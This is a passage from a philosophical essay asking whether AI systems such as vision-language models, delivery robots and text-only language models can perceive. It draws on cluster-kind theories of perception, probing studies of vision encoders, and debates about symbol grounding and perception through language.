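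An essentialist can also allow for some vagueness. If perception requires constancy and it is vague whether an animal has constancy, then it is also vague whether the animal perceives. Taylor replies that the essentialist must still exclude anything that clearly lacks one of the required properties, which he finds implausible for kinds that evolved gradually. But excluding such cases is quite plausible for some properties, since a creature with no senses at all clearly doesn't perceive, however much it resembles creatures that do. Taylor's arguments therefore count more strongly against a complete list of strict conditions than against the idea that perception has any strict conditions.

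Taylor replaces essentialism with the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of property cluster kinds. Members of such a kind tend to share a cluster of properties because common mechanisms produce them, but no property is strictly required. For example, dogs usually bark and have fur and four legs because of the genes and development they share. A dog that has lost a leg and can't bark is still a dog, but a furry toy that barks is not. Boyd's account also explains why psychologists who find an effect in thirty people expect to find it in others, since the same mechanisms are at work in everyone.

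Taylor chooses the properties in the cluster by their importance in psychological explanations. He keeps the three from Burge and adds availability to attention. Psychologists use attention to explain how the visual system selects information and assigns features to the right objects, and how what an animal sees guides what it does. Bees have attention too, so the requirement doesn't restrict perception to animals like us. Taylor expects the list to grow.

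On his view, a case can be indeterminate in three ways. A state may have only some of the properties, the mechanisms may be partly out of order, or it may be unclear whether a property is present. Attention, for instance, includes attending to a place, attending to an object and staying alert, so an animal with only some of these abilities may neither clearly have attention nor clearly lack it.

Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether people with blindsight perceive. Some of their abilities suggest that they do. A patient known as GY responded faster to targets in his blind area when a cue had directed his attention to the right place, and another patient, TN, found his way along a hallway full of obstacles. But a third patient, DB, seems to lack colour constancy, and GY was so convinced he saw nothing that he accused the experimenters of presenting nothing. The visual cortex, which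 is damaged in these patients, is also part of the mechanism that underlies normal sight.

The evidence for this example comes from different patients, so it doesn't establish that any one of them has this mixture of properties. More importantly, a missing property doesn't by itself make a case indeterminate, since the three-legged dog is still clearly a dog. To show that blindsight is a borderline case, Taylor would have to explain why losing constancy matters more to perception than losing a leg matters to being a dog. He states his conclusion conditionally, and his argument is best read as showing that perception can have borderline cases, not that these patients are among them.

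### Would a machine belong to the kind?

Under the cluster account, lacking one property no longer rules a machine out as a perceiver. But the account also requires the mechanisms that produce these properties in animals, and a machine might have every property in the cluster without those mechanisms.

Suppose the delivery robot with the cheaper camera, which assumes flat ground, can also concentrate its processing on one part of the scene, and that sudden movement can draw this processing elsewhere. (Many AI models contain an operation called "attention", but the name alone doesn't show that they can do this.) The robot would then arguably have all four of Taylor's properties. If these were necessary and sufficient, it would perceive, whatever it was made of. On the cluster account, it might only resemble a perceiver, as the barking toy resembles a dog.

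The mechanisms Taylor lists include neural factors, DNA and the machinery that turns genes into bodily traits. No delivery robot has any of these. But in a footnote about differences between species, Taylor accepts that neural mechanisms can count as the same if they are unified by function. He isn't discussing machines there, but the same reasoning might apply to them. The answer depends on how abstractly we describe the mechanism:

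| Description of the mechanism | Person | Jumping spider | Delivery robot | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes build nerve cells that process light | yes | yes | no | no |
| Assumptions about the world help to turn an image into estimates of size and distance | yes | not established | yes | no |
| A sensor's signal controls a response | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The top row excludes every robot and the bottom row includes the thermostat. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) explains the general problem, which the philosopher Carl Craver raised for property cluster kinds. If two mechanisms underlie schizophrenia, then on this account we should split it into two disorders. But whether we count one mechanism or two depends on how much detail we include, and Craver argues that the right amount depends on what we want to explain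 or control, not on nature alone.

Craver's problem also arises when different causes lead to the same mechanism. Evolution produced the processes that estimate size and distance in animals, while engineers or a training program produced them in robots. The animal and the robot belong to different kinds if we classify them by origin, but they may belong to the same kind if we classify them by the process now at work. Onishi and Serpico examine two attempts to repair the cluster account and conclude that human interests will remain part of any satisfactory account of natural kinds.

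We still can't classify the robot however we like, because we can check which inferences each description supports. If a drug blurs people's vision, it may well do the same to chimpanzees, but it won't affect the robot. Biological details matter for inferences like this, and they matter in medicine too. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) argues that a disease's symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment tend to go together because of a mechanism in the body. But we can predict some illusions without knowing whether nerve cells or chips do the calculation. If people and the robot both rely on where someone's feet meet the ground, hiding a box under that person's feet should mislead them both.

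The functional description seems more relevant to whether the robot perceives. The explanations of vision that impress Burge concern how a visual system gets from an image to a distal object, and DNA plays no part in them. DNA in general can't distinguish perceivers from other things either, because peas have it too. Taylor presumably means the particular genes involved in building visual systems, but the more exactly we specify these, the harder it is to include both people and spiders.

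Even so, the properties in the middle row of the table are not enough to make the robot a member of the kind. On the cluster account, something must also explain why the four properties occur together. Boyd allows that some properties in a cluster may sustain others. In an animal, for instance, attention selects what to track, constancy makes the result useful from different positions, and success in action strengthens both. If training produced the same mutual support in a robot, that would be a good reason to group it with animals, but the resemblance would be much closer to a coincidence if engineers had added each feature separately for unrelated reasons.

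Taylor says that if instances of perception turned out to have nothing in common even at the functional level, we would have to revise the claim that perception is a natural kind. Animal perception and robot perception might also be two different kinds that share a name, just as jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that are both called "jade".

### Five things people call "degree"

IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, a short essay in an online philosophy magazine, observes that the criteria for perception are vague, and also that some animals perceive more information per second than others. Either observation might lead someone to say that perception comes in degrees, but they are quite different. People use the phrase in at least five ways:

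- How well a system perceives. A person sees better with new glasses, but she could already see without them.
- Whether it is a borderline case. If Taylor is right about blindsight, there is no definite answer to whether GY perceives the targets in his blind area.
- How many properties of the cluster it has. The camera on a tripod is sensory and has size constancy, but it has no attention and guides no whole machine, so it has two of Taylor's four.
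- Where it lies on several independent dimensions. One robot might see fine detail in a narrow field, while another sees coarsely in every direction, without either perceiving more overall.
- How confident we are that it perceives. An inspector who can watch a robot move but can't examine its software might be 50% confident.

A system's accuracy, the number of properties it has and how clear a case of perception it is can vary separately. A number-plate camera can improve from 90% to 99% accuracy without gaining another property of the cluster. A robot with three of the four properties might still be a clear case, just as a three-legged dog is clearly a dog. The count also depends on how we divide the properties. A robot with everything on Taylor's list except constancy has three properties out of four, but if we list constancy of size, shape and colour separately, the same robot has three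 out of six.

Being 50% confident that something perceives is especially easy to confuse with thinking that it half-perceives. If I toss a coin and cover it, I should be 50% confident that it landed heads, but it hasn't landed half heads, and I could settle the question by looking. In a borderline case, someone could know every relevant fact and still find no definite answer.

Being unsure whether a machine perceives and knowing that it is a borderline case lead to different expectations about a group. Suppose ten robots have the same design and software, and we are 50% confident that robots of this type perceive. If perceiving is all-or-nothing, either all ten perceive or none does. The expected number of perceivers is five, but the actual number must be zero or ten. If we instead knew that the design was a borderline case, all ten robots would be borderline, and there would be no unknown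 number of perceivers to discover.

A sharp boundary can also be hard to find. Burge says that no single test determines whether the visual system or a later process classifies a face as angry, so researchers have to combine several sorts of evidence. He still treats where perception ends as a question that experiments could answer. Being unsure whether a machine perceives is therefore not evidence that it lies somewhere between perceiving and not perceiving.

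### A threshold or a slope?

The best argument for gradualism is that we can construct a smooth series from a system that registers a stimulus to one that seems to perceive. Take a camera that reports a height of 1.8 m when a person of that height stands 10 m away. At other distances *D*, it reports

1.8 m × (10 m / *D*)^(1 − *w*),

where *w* is how far it corrects for distance. With *w* at 0, the report simply follows the size of the image, so it falls to 0.9 m when the person moves back to 20 m. With *w* at 0.5, the camera reports about 1.27 m, and at 0.9 about 1.68 m. With *w* at 1, it reports 1.8 m at any distance, which is full size constancy.

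Evolution or training could increase *w* by tiny steps, and unlike the reactor, this series of cameras has no point at which the behaviour suddenly changes. Wherever we put the boundary, the cameras on either side will behave almost identically. This is true even if we put it between no correction and any correction, since raising *w* from 0 to 0.01 changes the report at 20 m by only 6 mm. It is hard to believe that so small a change separates registering an image from perceiving a person's height.

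A defender of a threshold can reply that the cameras in the series differ only in how well they perceive. A report of 0.91 m for someone who is 1.8 m tall is still an estimate of her height, though a bad one. A state can be slightly or wildly inaccurate, but it must have accuracy conditions to be inaccurate at all, and it seems to make no sense for a state to only partly have them. This is the strongest argument for a threshold, because the capacity to be wrong was what distinguished perception from registration.

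But the reply assumes that the report is already an estimate of height. When *w* is 0 or 0.01, we can predict nearly everything the camera does by saying that it measures the image. When *w* is 0.9, saying that it estimates height, with some error, is much more useful. Burge attributes accuracy conditions only where they help to explain something, and how much they help changes gradually along the series. Gradualism therefore seems more convincing for a single ability such as this one. A threshold is more plausible if perception involves several abilities that depend on each other and appear together.

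Burge's claim about perception, memory, anticipation and the guidance of action suggests a way to test gradualism against a threshold view. If each of the four occurred in half of the species examined, and they occurred independently, one species in sixteen would have all four, one would have none, and the other fourteen would have some but not all. If the four always occurred together, no species would have only some of them. Finding many species with only some would therefore favour gradualism, while finding few or none would favour a threshold. Related species may have inherited the same abilities, so the best evidence would come from lineages in which vision evolved separately.

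Machines allow a more direct test, because researchers can save copies of a robot's software throughout its training and examine each copy. Gradualism predicts that the abilities will improve separately and smoothly. If there is a threshold, they should improve together within a short stretch of training, and disabling one should damage the others.

An apparent jump could come from the test, though. Suppose a robot passes only if it identifies an object correctly in ten views in a row, and its success in each view is independent of the others. If its chance of success in each view rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of passing rises from 11% to 60%. Researchers would also need to measure the success rate for single views to tell whether the ability jumped or only the pass rate did.

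## Which part of an AI system, if any, does the perceiving?

We also can't tell from a pass rate how a system gets its answers. Suppose we show a vision-language model a photograph of a banana and ask what colour it is. If it answers "yellow", it may have used the photograph or relied on how often "banana" and "yellow" appear together in text. We could find out by showing it a photograph of a banana painted blue.

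*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports tests in which classic visual illusions were altered so that the right answer changed, as it would if one line of the Müller-Lyer figure were lengthened. Many models kept giving the original answer. Such a model may do well on the original figures because it has memorised them, so its right answers are poor evidence that it perceives the lines.

The same output can come from perceiving in one system and from guessing in another. On some accounts of perception, whether a state counts as perception depends on where it occurs in the system's processing. To apply these accounts to a machine, we need to know what separates perception from thought in people, and whether the same distinction makes sense for a vision-language model.

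### Applying the human distinction to a model

*The perception/cognition distinction* (Nes, Sundberg and Watzl, 2021) reviews the main proposals for how perceiving differs from thinking. One is that they feel different, since seeing a tree is usually more vivid than thinking about one. We can't apply this to a model without first deciding whether it is conscious. The other proposals concern how a system represents things, how its parts are connected and how its states depend on the world, all of which we can study from outside.

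The philosopher Jacob Beck argues that perception represents magnitudes in a format that mirrors them. He relies on Weber's law, according to which the smallest difference we can notice grows in proportion to the size of what we are comparing. If someone can just tell 100 g from 105 g, she will need a difference of about 10 g at 200 g. This makes sense if the internal states representing two weights become more alike as the ratio between the weights approaches one, because random noise then makes the states easier to confuse. Written numerals don't work like this, since "49.9" looks more like "39.9" than like "50".

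Researchers could check whether a vision encoder produces similar lists of numbers for similar magnitudes. But the language model also turns words into lists of numbers, and it could easily learn similar lists for "49.9" and "50". If similar magnitudes get similar lists in the processing of both pictures and words, we can't use format to tell which part of the model perceives.

Burge and Block look instead at the structure of what a state represents. Thoughts can contain "not", "or" and "if". In an old story, Chrysippus's dog chases its quarry to a fork, sniffs one path, finds no scent and runs down the other, apparently reasoning that its quarry took one path or the other. Vision doesn't seem to have an "or". A Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that we can see with either of two square faces nearer. We see one face nearer and then the other, but never a cube with "one or the other"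 nearer. A vision-language model can write that either face might be nearer, but applying the test to its encoder is much harder, because we would have to establish what it takes for a list of numbers to mean "or".

Another proposal is that perception is encapsulated, meaning that it draws only on the senses and its own limited store of information. The Müller-Lyer illusion is evidence for this, because knowing about it doesn't make it go away. Researchers disagree about whether human vision is fully encapsulated, because attention affects visual processing at every level, and some experiments suggest that believing something is a banana makes it look yellower.

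In the common design of vision-language model, the encoder is encapsulated because it processes the picture without access to the question. It may not even have access to other pictures. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, gave the model Qwen3-VL-8B two images and found that altering the first didn't change the encoder's output for the second. Inside the language model, encapsulation can depend on the order of the input. In many such models each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the question can affect how the model processes the picture only if the question comes first. It would be odd if swapping their order turned perception into thought. Encapsulation is also easy to achieve, since a program that compresses photographs has it too.

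Block's markers come from experiments on human vision. In adaptation, looking at something for a while changes how the next thing looks. For example, after a minute of watching a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards. In pop-out, a red dot among green ones is obvious at once, however many green ones there are. In binocular rivalry, each eye gets a different picture and the viewer sees them alternately. On this approach, the perceptual system is roughly whatever produces these effects, so the approach is similar to Taylor's cluster account.

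These markers mostly describe brains like ours. The encoder Zhang tested can't adapt from one picture to the next, because it processes each picture independently. It also lacks the two eyes needed for rivalry. Pop-out is easier to test, but psychologists usually measure it by how little the search slows down as they add dots. An encoder that processes all patches in parallel may take the same time for any picture of a given size, however many dots it contains. Failing these tests would show that the model's vision differs from ours, which we already know. Passing one might not show much either, since an ordinary camera with automatic exposure adapts to bright light.

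Stimulus-dependence is the proposal that transfers best. Beck holds that the proximal stimulus causally sustains a perceptual state in a way that it doesn't sustain a thought. Ben Phillips (not the Phillips who debated Block) similarly says that a perceptual process has the function of letting the proximal stimulus control what the process represents. Some thoughts also partly depend on a stimulus. If I look at a dog and think "that dog is hungry", I need the dog in view to think of it as "that dog", but the idea of hunger doesn't depend on the stimulus in this way. Beck says that in perception, what we attribute to the thing should also depend on the stimulus.

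We can apply this test at any point in a model by changing the picture and checking which states change with it. The blue banana example applies it to the final answer. The test is too broad to be a complete definition of perception, since it would count thermostats as perceiving, but it can show us where in a model the states stop depending on the picture.

### Does the encoder find objects?

The encoder starts with patches, and a mug may cover thirty of them. Psychologists call the grouping of features into one object binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, investigated whether encoders do it without any component designed for the purpose. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal states without changing the network. The probe received the lists for two patches, *x* and *y*,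 and estimated the probability that both belonged to the same object:

*P*(same object) = σ(*x*ᵀ*W* *y* + *b*).

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the probe learns *W* and *b* in training. Multiplying entries of the two lists helps the probe tell whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose one entry is +1 for patches of a mug and −1 for patches of a plate. The product is +1 for two patches of the same object and −1 for a mixed pair. The sum is 2 for two mug patches, −2 for two plate patches and 0 for a mixed pair, so no single cut-off separates the matching pairs from the mixed ones. Li and colleagues found that multiplying probes did much better than one that only added. Encoders of this type also compare patches by multiplying, so they could in principle use the same information.

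Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always output "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. With DINOv2-Large, an encoder that learns from images alone, the probe reached 90.2%, making nearly two thirds fewer errors. It reached 82.9% with CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, and 76.3% with MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches. The three encoders have broadly the same architecture, so the training method seems to affect whether an encoder binds.

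A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether DINOv2-Large uses the binding signal, Li and colleagues took the part of each list that carried it, shuffled it among the patches of a picture, and retrained the component that outlines objects. Its score for outlining individual objects, which measures overlap with outlines drawn by people, fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they inserted the correct grouping instead, the score rose to 37.0%. This suggests that the signal is useful, but the probe may not separate binding from everything else in the list, in which case shuffling might have damaged other information too. Li and colleagues say they have not established that binding improves performance on tasks.

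The signal also has limits. Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The middle layers of the network increasingly told the individual cars apart, but later layers treated all the red cars as the same. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, found that binding weakens with distance. The probability that the probe links two patches of one object roughly follows

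*P*(same | *d*) = *a* e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*,

where *d* is the distance between them in patches. In one test with DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ was about 5.5, so the part that depends on distance shrinks by almost two thirds every five or six patches. Across object sizes, the probe's accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more.

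As Singal says, some of this is unsurprising because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. It doesn't show that the encoder fails to perceive large objects. The philosopher Richard Heck has suggested that human perception, too, may represent spatial relations only between things fairly close together. An encoder might also connect the two ends of a bus through the patches between them. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the probe correctly joined separate visible parts of the same deer, even though another deer overlapped it.

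Binding within one picture still isn't constancy, which has to survive changes in light or viewpoint.

### Does the language model use what the encoder holds?

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares a vision encoder on its own with the same encoder connected to a language model. In one task, a dot marks a point in a photograph, and a second photograph shows the same scene from another viewpoint or in different light, with four dots labelled A to D. The task is to pick the dot that marks the same point. Fu and colleagues first used the encoder alone, choosing the dot whose patch had the encoder output most similar to that of the original dot's patch. They then connected the encoder to a language model and asked the whole system for the letter. They also repeated the question with a blank image.

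These are the results with DINOv2 as the encoder:

| Task | Chance | Encoder read directly | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in another view or light | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Same part of a similar object | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Which of two objects is nearer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |

On the two matching tasks, the whole model did no better than it would have done without the images, although the encoder's output contained enough information to do well. The pattern of its answers also resembled the one it produced when given a blank image. On those tasks, the model's answers therefore largely failed the test of stimulus-dependence, although the encoder's states passed it.

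Fu and colleagues could still do most of the matching using the picture's lists from deep inside the language model, so the information hadn't simply disappeared along the way. Adjusting the prompt helped little. Training the language model on 5,000 extra examples per task generally helped more than giving the same training to the encoder or to the connection between them. After this training, the language model's attention to the marked points also increased.

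The comparison is somewhat unfair to the whole model. For the direct readout, researchers supplied the positions of the dots and the method of comparison, while the model had to find the dots, work out what to compare and turn the result into a letter. For the distance task, they also trained a component to estimate depth. The table shows what researchers could extract from the encoder, which may be more than a language model could reasonably be expected to extract without training.

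Zhang's experiments with newer models address part of this problem. The first picture in each pair contained four shapes, and the second contained exact copies in new positions. Qwen3-VL-8B had to pick the copy that matched a marked shape, and it was right 41% of the time. A readout given the shapes' locations could get every item right, which is unsurprising with exact copies. Zhang also trained a probe on the model's states at the position where it produces its answer, so the probe had no more information about the shapes than the model had at that point. This probe was right 64% of the time. The model had compared the shapes to some extent but did not use the result in its answer.

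To check this, Zhang removed the signal the probe relied on, and in other trials doubled or quadrupled its strength. The model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the signal seems to have played no part in the answer. Zhang edited only one layer, however, and the model might have used the information elsewhere.

The result was different for photographs. On tasks such as matching the same part of two different animals, the probe at the answer position did no better than the model, at about 43%. A readout from the relevant parts of the pictures did 16 points better, so the model's processing of the pictures contained information that never reached the answer. On matching points in different views of one scene, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 77% of the time. Zhang's test isn't identical to Fu and colleagues', but 77% is so far above their 17% that we shouldn't treat the older result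 as a general fact about vision-language models.

One suggested explanation for such failures is that models rely on words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that they do best when they can name what they have to match. Zhang agrees that names help, but finds that the gap between the probe and the answer is about as large for familiar shapes as for nameless squiggles. The model can name a marked familiar shape and, given a shape's name, find its letter. If it did one after the other, it would be right about 82% of the time, but it answers the combined question correctly only 63% of the time.

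Both the encoder and the language model process visual information. Because the encoder in Zhang's experiments handles each picture separately, any comparison between pictures has to happen in the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information about which regions belong together builds up over the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. In three models, Takishita, Gala and colleagues weakened the encoder's ability to combine information across a picture and found that the language model could largely compensate (*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, 2025).

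Perception in such a model, if there is any, therefore needn't end at the encoder. This is even clearer for models trained on images and text together from the start. Some of these feed image patches into the same network that handles words, so they have no component that corresponds to the encoder. We would have to look for states that depend on the picture and help produce the response, wherever they occur.

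### Who would the perceiver be?

Even if we found such states, we would still have to say whose perception they belong to. There are at least four candidates.

The encoder is the least plausible candidate for the perceiver when it is part of a larger system, for the same reason that a person's visual cortex doesn't see. When it works alone, as in a program that sorts photographs, it isn't part of anything larger that might perceive, but it has no goals or actions that its states could guide.

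"The model" can mean either the weights or everything running on them at a given moment. The weights are numbers fixed by training. They don't change when someone uploads a picture, so they can at most give a system the ability to perceive. As for the running model, suppose one user uploads a picture of a smoking frying pan while another uploads a picture of a sleeping dog. If the running model as a whole were the perceiver, it would perceive both. But neither conversation can draw on the other's picture, so nothing the system does could depend on both together.

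A single conversation has more unity, because the picture of the frying pan can affect every later answer in it, including answers about whether to call the fire brigade. But it is a strange sort of perceiver. It ends when the user leaves, and different computers may handle different turns. It also receives only what the user chooses to show it, so it cannot detect whether the pan has caught fire unless the user uploads another picture.

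Of the candidates for the perceiver, an agent with a camera and tools best fits Burge's idea of a whole individual. If it turns the camera to a stove, sees flames and shuts off the gas, its visual states guide what it does, and its actions change what it sees next. The agent may also outlast any one model. Engineers could replace the language model in a delivery robot but keep its map, memory and body, and it would be natural to say that the same robot now sees better.

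Putting a model in a robot doesn't guarantee this unity. A robot might brake using a separate distance sensor, while its language model only chats with passers-by about the camera's pictures. It might then stop for a child but say no when asked whether there is a child in front of it. DF also acted on information missing from her answers when she posted a letter through a slot whose angle she couldn't report. But DF had many other abilities that made her one individual, whereas this robot may be little more than two devices housed together.

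### When do many parts make one agent?

Prentner and Fields (2019) studied this question in *Using AI Methods to Evaluate a Minimal Model for Perception*, with networks of units that are each on or off. A rule determines each unit's next state from the number of messages it receives. They make the large assumption that every unit is an agent with yes-or-no experiences, but the calculations don't depend on it.

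A network of this kind eventually settles into a stable pattern. With four units wired in one way, the state 1010 alternates with 0101 forever, while different wiring leads the same starting state into a cycle of three. Prentner and Fields treat such patterns as the lasting entities in the network. They also require the network to do something as a whole, such as perceive. They count it as perceiving to the extent that the pattern it settles into reveals the input.

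They measured this in bits of information. The input was three on-or-off signals, each of which had a 5% chance of flipping. A signal like this loses

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits,

so three of them can carry at most 3 × 0.71, or about 2.14 bits. Prentner and Fields took networks of 16 units and improved their rules by a process modelled on evolution, repeatedly keeping the best fifth and recombining them. After 50 generations, networks with a few well-connected hubs had gone from an average of 0.33 bits to 2.08, close to the maximum. Networks laid out as a grid reached only 1.57. The final patterns generally didn't resemble the input, so a network could distinguish the inputs without copying them. Prentner and Fields describe these results as preliminary.

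They hold that stable patterns and success at a task are necessary but not sufficient for a network to count as one agent. They also discuss what else an agent might need, including the ability to make decisions, a body that separates it from its surroundings, and consciousness. This caution seems right, because the two conditions are easy to meet at several levels at once. An encoder can reliably group patches, a conversation can answer questions about a picture, and a robot can get past a bollard, so we can't identify which of them is the agent from the two conditions alone.

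Prentner and Fields expect larger networks to contain hubs within hubs, which we could describe as agents made of smaller agents. But they say this hierarchy is "observer-relative", because it depends on how finely we divide the network. If that is true of perceivers in general, someone could count a camera and its owner as a single perceiver just by choosing to group them together.

### Does relativity let anything count?

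An attribution can be relative to the system something belongs to without being relative to the person making the attribution. Whether a wall is load-bearing depends on the building it is in, and an identical wall elsewhere might hold up nothing. But for a given building, it isn't up to us whether the wall is load-bearing. Whether a state is perceptual could depend on a system's organisation in the same way.

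In Zhang's models, for example, a small set of components in the language model compares two pictures. Training only these components, 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy at matching parts of different objects by 25 to 28 percentage points. The encoder stayed the same, so it produced the same states for the same pictures before and after training, but the rest of the system used those states more. If a state has to guide the whole system to count as its perception, the training strengthened the case that the system perceives.

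Attributions that are relative in this way can still be false. For example, the edits gave evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B doesn't use information about which shapes match when it answers, although someone who looked only at Zhang's probe might have said that it perceives the matches and uses them. We can test any proposed subject the same way, by altering a state in one part and seeing whether the rest behaves differently. For the camera, its owner and the dog, most changes inside the camera wouldn't affect the dog. If they did, for example because the camera controlled the dog's feeder, we would have a reason to treat the two as connected, but not as one perceiver.

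Deciding where to draw the boundary is harder. A robot and the fleet it belongs to might both pass such a test, if every robot slows down when one camera detects ice. We could say that the robot with that camera perceives the ice and tells the others, or that the fleet perceives it through one of its cameras. The better description would depend on how much information the robots share, how quickly they share it, and whether they act separately. If they shared every picture instantly and had no separate plans, the fleet would be a better candidate for the perceiver than any one robot. A robot that received only occasional warnings from the others would be more like a person who hears about the ice from a neighbour.

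## Can a model that takes in only text perceive anything?

Someone whose neighbour warns her about ice on the road learns that it is there without perceiving it. A text-only model seems to be in the same position about everything, because it receives only text. This is the usual reason for denying that such models perceive. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a model without sensors infers the content of a word from neighbouring words, whereas people get that content through their senses.

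Many people also doubt that the model's words are about anything. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system of pure symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads her only to more words she doesn't know. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and concluded that some symbols must be connected directly to the senses. According to *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), the most commonly accepted view is that text-only models fail to solve this problem.

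### Yetman's argument

Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, questions whether a model needs senses like ours to solve it. He starts from the idea that perceptual processing begins with receptivity to some source of signal. Light waves, pressure waves and airborne chemicals are all sources of perceptual signal, because an agent that responds to their properties in the right way can, with further processing, perceive the world through them. His argument has two premises:

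1. Text written by people carries enough information about the world to be a possible source of perceptual signal for a suitably receptive agent.
2. Recent large language models are suitably receptive.

Yetman concludes that a model can ground its symbols without any input besides text, but he says explicitly that his premises don't entail that language models perceive. Receptivity is only the start of perceptual processing, and even a thermostat is receptive to heat.

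There is good evidence that text contains a lot of information about what people can perceive. *Language captures rich information about perceptibility* asked people and two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, how likely someone would be to see or hear various things. The questions varied whether the thing was next to the observer, across the street or a block away, and whether the observer glanced or stared. Sighted people and people blind from birth gave very similar answers. The models' answers correlated highly with both groups', although the models underestimated how well people can perceive.

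But knowing such things is different from perceiving. The blind participants knew roughly how far away a person can see an object, though they had never seen one. Tests of sensory knowledge may not even distinguish models that take in images from models that don't. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), BERT, an older text-only model, had the best overall score on one such test, 72.21%.

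The signal would also have to be text that the model receives in use, such as a message saying that the banana on the sender's desk has gone brown. Perception is of a particular banana, here and now, whereas the training text contains information about bananas in general, such as that they turn brown.

An experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives premise 2 some support. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could predict from the model's internal states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, or about one square per board. The model had recovered the state of something that its input never described. But the moves in Othello completely determine the board, whereas a sentence about a road leaves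 most facts about the road unspecified.

Harnad would reject Yetman's conclusion. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) holds that a definition can ground a new word only if the learner has already grounded the words in the definition. Someone who knows horses and stripes can learn from a description what a zebra is, but a text-only model has no grounded words to start from. Yetman can reply that a model need not rely on definitions to learn from text. Patterns in light carry information for a newborn who understands nothing yet, and patterns in text might do the same for a model in training. Whether this is enough for the model's states to be about the world depends on one's theory of content. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for instance, also require that training selected those states for the information they carry.

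Even if Yetman is right about grounding, perceiving takes more. A historian's word "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon, but she can't perceive him.

### Perceiving and being told

Ruth Millikan argues in *Direct Perception Through Language* that understanding language is another form of sensory perception, so being told about something is much closer to perceiving it than it seems. On her view, if one thing is a sign of a second, and the second is a sign of a third, then the first is also a sign of the third. Rain sounds different on a roof and on snow, but we hear it as rain either way. Millikan adds that rain has another sound, "It's raining!", when the medium is English.

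*Why Verbal Understanding is Unlikely to be an Extended Form of Perception* criticises Millikan's thesis that understanding speech is a way of perceiving what the speech is about. Millikan rejects the philosopher Paul Grice's view that a hearer's task is to recognise what the speaker intends. If Grice is right, understanding "It's raining" requires recognising the speaker's intention, a step that hearing rain on the roof does not require. *Seeing and Hearing Meanings* discusses an intermediate view, that hearers perceive what an utterance means and can misperceive it, for example by hearing a question about drinks as a question about beer. Someone could accept this and still deny that a person who hears about beer perceives beer.

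Grice also defended a causal theory of perception, which holds that we perceive a thing only if it helps to cause our sensory state. This condition isn't enough for perception, because when a woman looks at her hand in daylight, the sun helps to cause her visual experience, but she sees her hand and not the sun. David Lewis later proposed that seeing also requires the experience to depend on the scene: if the scene had been different in any of many ways, the experience would have differed to match.

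A warning about ice does badly on this test. The neighbour would have written "the road is icy" whether the ice was thick or thin, and whether it began at her gate or at the corner. She could add more detail, but her message would still depend on what she believes. If she mistook a wet road for an icy one, she would write that it was icy, while a photograph would show a wet road. The philosopher Kendall Walton used this difference to argue that we literally see things through photographs but not through drawings, which depend on what the artist believes is there.

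Walton also imagined a machine that prints accurate descriptions of whatever is in front of it, without relying on anyone's beliefs. He denied that people reading the descriptions see the scene, because they make different kinds of mistakes from people looking at it. Someone reading that a tree is 85 feet high might misread the number as 35, but someone looking at the tree is far more likely to be wrong by a foot or two. A reader might confuse "house" with "hearse", while an observer might confuse a house with a barn.

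This argument is weaker for language models than for human readers. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Blind Spot for Large Language Models* that a model receives words as numbers and never sees the shapes of the letters. It is therefore unlikely to confuse "house" with "hearse". Its internal states for "house" and "barn" may well be more alike than those for "house" and "hearse", because people write similar things about houses and barns.

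A delivery robot could use Walton's machine. Suppose its rangefinder writes "person, 10.0 m ahead" ten times a second, and a text-only model reads these lines and controls the brakes. The text gives the person's position relative to the robot, and it depends on where she is without relying on anyone's beliefs. It is hard to see why sending the measurement as characters instead of voltages should rule out perception. But the perceiver, if there is one, would be the whole robot, including the rangefinder. The model alone would be like a person's visual cortex. In an ordinary chat, the model gets its text from a user who has already done any perceiving.

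### Asking a model to "see"

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tested whether a prompt can make a text-only model represent things more as a vision model does. They gave Qwen3 models picture captions and had them continue each one for 128 tokens. One prompt asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, another asked it to imagine hearing it, and a third mentioned neither sense. Wang and colleagues then averaged the model's internal lists of numbers over all layers and all the continuation's tokens, which gave one list per caption.

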